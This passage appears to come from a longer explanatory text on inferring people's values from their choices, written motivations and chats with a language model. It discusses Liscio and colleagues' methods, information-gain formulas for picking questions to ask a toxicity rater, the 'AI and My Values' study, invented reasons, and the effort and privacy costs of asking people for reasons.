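Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it scored 100 and came first however participants divided their points. All five values were relevant to the two most popular options, municipal leadership and residents' own initiatives, so a participant who gave every point to these two would have a five-way tie. The choice between the two might still indicate something about a participant's values, because participants mostly mentioned leadership when explaining support for municipal leadership and self-determination when explaining support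 for residents' initiatives. The yes-or-no table loses this difference because it marks every value as relevant to both options.

Liscio and colleagues then tried several ways of adding the motivations. The main method finds cases where a participant's motivation for an option mentions one value, but the ranking from their choices puts an unmentioned value above it. It then treats the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that option for that participant and recomputes the scores. Another method uses motivations only to break ties, and a third finds conflicts between motivations for different options. The combined method applies all three.

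Suppose a participant gives 60 points to municipal leadership and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places, and explains the first choice by saying that someone has to take charge.

| Value | Score from points | Score after resolving conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

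The tie-breaking step then puts leadership first, but it also puts cooperation and self-determination above cost-effectiveness, although the participant mentioned none of the three. The method took points from cost-effectiveness because it had ranked above leadership, but not from cooperation and self-determination, which had only tied with leadership. The participant's motivation supports putting leadership first but not the order of the rest.

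To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used only choices. Using only motivations worked almost as well. The methods that used motivations did better partly because the evaluators had read the motivations too, and so were likely to agree with them.

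The evaluators often couldn't settle the ranking themselves. About a quarter of their 1,047 responses were "I do not know", and they agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons that both answered. Motivations therefore leave a good deal of ambiguity even for careful human readers. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants would be better.

They also designed a system that chooses which participants to ask for clarification. A language model labels the values in each motivation, and the system contacts the participants whose value ranking from choices differs most from their ranking from motivations. It asks whether it interpreted their motivations correctly, then retrains the language model on their answers. A conflict between the rankings may come from a mistake by the language model or from a real inconsistency, for example when people act against the values they profess.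 In the second case, the participant could reconsider the choice or explain it further.

The researchers simulated the questioning by looking up the annotators' labels instead of asking the participants. Each round simulated questions to another 39 participants. The results were no better than with participants picked at random, or with motivations picked because the language model's predictions for them were uncertain.

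One likely reason is how the system measures conflict. Opposite rankings of the five values are a distance of 20 apart, and the average distance between participants' two rankings was 8. Someone whose motivations mention none of the five values gets a five-way tie, which has a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties. The system therefore scores such a participant as more conflicted than average, and it did tend to select people who had written little.

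### Choosing the next question

The developer can instead choose the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the rater's values the most. Let $Y$ be the answer to question $x$, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(Y \mid x) - \sum_v P(v)\, H(Y \mid x, v).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew the rater's values, for example because the rater sometimes makes mistakes. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the values. The table applies the formula to the toxicity rater, with A and B equally likely, and includes an added example, a sarcastic remark that raters with either value set find hard to judge.

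| Question | Chance of the answer under A | Under B | Uncertainty about the answer (nats) | Expected information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this crude insult against a group toxic? (yes) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Is this sarcastic remark toxic? (yes) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Is this polite, demeaning claim toxic? (yes) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Why is this crude insult toxic? (mentions the group) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.688 | 0.133 |

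The polite, demeaning claim is the most informative item to ask about. A common strategy, which Liscio and colleagues used as a baseline, is to ask about the item with the least certain label. This strategy can't distinguish the claim from the sarcastic remark because their labels are equally uncertain, even though only the claim's label depends on the rater's values.

Picking the item with the largest disagreement usually gives a similar result to the formula, but not always. If A and B give "toxic" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on one comment, and 0.35 and 0.01 on another, they disagree more on the first (0.4 against 0.34), but the expected information is larger on the second (0.120 nats against 0.102) because a "toxic" label there would almost rule out B.

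A reason for an old label provides about a third as much information as a label on the best new comment. Asking for reasons is useful when the developer can't find or write comments that separate the value sets. Further questions provide less information as the developer learns more. For example, after one label on a polite but demeaning claim, a second such label provides only 0.146 nats.

To use the formula, a developer needs a list of candidate value sets and the probability of each answer under each set. An open conversation can reveal values that the developer hadn't listed. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) describes how an artificial agent might hold such a conversation during a public debate about COVID-19 rules. When the values it has inferred from the arguments of a participant called Amber differ from those of the wider group, the agent shows them to her and asks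 why she voted for a particular proposal. The paper recommends concrete questions because people often give incomplete or hypothetical answers to general questions about values. It proposes this method but doesn't test it.

### Letting people judge the inferred values

For *AI and My Values*, 20 people in their twenties chatted with a language model for several weeks and then judged the values it had inferred. The researchers told the model to act as a curious friend and bring up new topics, and didn't mention values in its instructions. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each.

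In one test, a model answered questions on participants' behalf about wealth, community and topics they had chosen. The participants then rated the answers without knowing how the researchers had produced each one. The table converts their ratings to a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me").

| What the model used to write the answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
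| The person's answers to a survey of values | 73% |
| Nothing about the person | 51% |
| Values opposite to the person's | 35% |

The ratings follow the expected order, but a single favourable judgment is weak evidence. On the question about community and individual freedom, even the answers based on opposite values averaged 42%. One participant gave high ratings to both the matching and the opposite answers because they captured different sides of his outlook.

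Vague or flattering text is less likely to succeed when people must choose between two descriptions. Participants also saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their survey answers and one the model inferred from their chats. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the survey chart. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. The survey was also a self-description, so the choice partly tested whether participants described themselves consistently.

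The same reasoning applies to a value profile of the toxicity rater. Suppose raters accept a true profile 90% of the time and a false but agreeable one 70% of the time. If the rater accepts a profile that describes A, the probability of A rises only from 0.5 to 0.56. If the developer instead shows profiles of A and B side by side, and raters pick the true one 75% of the time, the probability of A rises to 0.75 when the rater picks A. The developer should ask before showing any explanation. *AI and My Values*, in which participants could later read the model's reasoning for each of 57 survey items, warns that a persuasive explanation can sway people whether or not it is accurate.

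Participants in this study judged the inferred values but didn't correct them. A correction could be more informative, because a rater who rejects a profile might explain that they mark insults as toxic because of the wording. Liscio and colleagues suggest letting participants adjust the estimated ranking, but haven't tested this.

Gaps in the conversations also affected the inferred values. One participant pointed out that someone who talks mostly about their job will be judged mostly on their job. Another noticed that the model ranked technology and mathematics above topics he had never discussed. Participants can notice such gaps and supply the missing information, which further analysis of the same chats could not do.

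### Reasons made up afterwards

People may not know why they chose a label, and may make up a reason when asked. Liscio and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning, and they don't claim to model how individuals make moral decisions. Their method relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating, so a choice based on deliberation should leave traces in its motivation. This view doesn't help with quick, intuitive judgments, which many toxicity labels may be.

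If raters invent some of their reasons, the reasons are weaker evidence of their values but can still be useful. Suppose that half the time, raters give whichever reason sounds best, and that they mention the group in 90% of those cases regardless of their values. The chance of mentioning it is then 0.85 under A and 0.60 under B. One reason that mentions the group raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.59, compared with 0.73 when all reasons are sincere.

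The developer also has to know how often raters invent reasons. If a rater with B always invents them and mentions the group 85% of the time, the developer can't use reasons to distinguish that rater from one with A who invents them half the time.

Other sources of information can separate these two raters. The developer can keep only the value sets that are compatible with the labels, the reasons and the rater's choice between profiles:

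$$I \subseteq I_{\text{labels}} \cap I_{\text{reasons}} \cap I_{\text{choices}}.$$

Each source of information can rule out value sets that the others allow, so adding a source either shrinks the identified set or leaves it unchanged. Reasons can therefore be useful even if they aren't fully reliable, provided the developer's assumptions allow for raters inventing some of them. If the developer wrongly assumes that all reasons are sincere, the remaining value sets may not include the rater's true values.

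Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Someone who wants to appear considerate may write that an insult demeans a group, tick the matching box in a questionnaire and approve the matching profile, all for that reason. In the example with half the reasons invented, three mentions of the group raise the probability of A to 0.74 if raters decide separately each time whether to invent a reason. If half the raters always invent their reasons and the other half never do, the same three mentions raise it only to 0.62. A label on a polite, demeaning claim is a useful check because it shows whether the rater applies the stated reason to a new case. It would be better to collect that label before asking for any reasons, because raters who have already given a reason may choose a label just to be consistent with it.

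### Effort and privacy

Reasons take longer to give than labels. If writing a reason takes four times as long as labelling a comment, the toxicity rater provides about 11 times as much information per minute by labelling polite, demeaning claims as by writing reasons. In the Dutch survey, where motivations were optional, 36% of participants wrote none. They may hold different values from those who did, so the motivations could give a biased picture of the population. Participants in *AI and My Values* spent an average of 3.3 hours chatting before an interview of about 90 minutes, which would be impractical for most annotation projects.

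*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* lists participants' time and effort among the things to consider when deciding whether the inferred values are good enough to use. The developer could stop questioning the toxicity rater once every remaining value set leads to the same decisions.

Extra information can also reveal things people would rather keep private. When participants in *AI and My Values* saw a map of the topics from their chats, several were impressed, but one said she felt "exposed". Seventeen of the 20 worried about companies using such technology to profile people's values. When they imagined employers, friends or family seeing the map, many wanted it to be accurate for their own use but wanted to choose what others could see. One participant would share feelings with an AI system only if nothing identified her.

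Removing names may not be enough to protect raters' privacy, because a written reason can mention a rater's job, religion or family. A label on a well-chosen comment usually reveals less about the rater's life, though it still reveals something about their values. The developer can also extract the information they need from the reasons and then delete the text. *AI and My Values* used pseudonyms, kept the chats and interview recordings on encrypted drives, and set a 30-day limit for deleting them.
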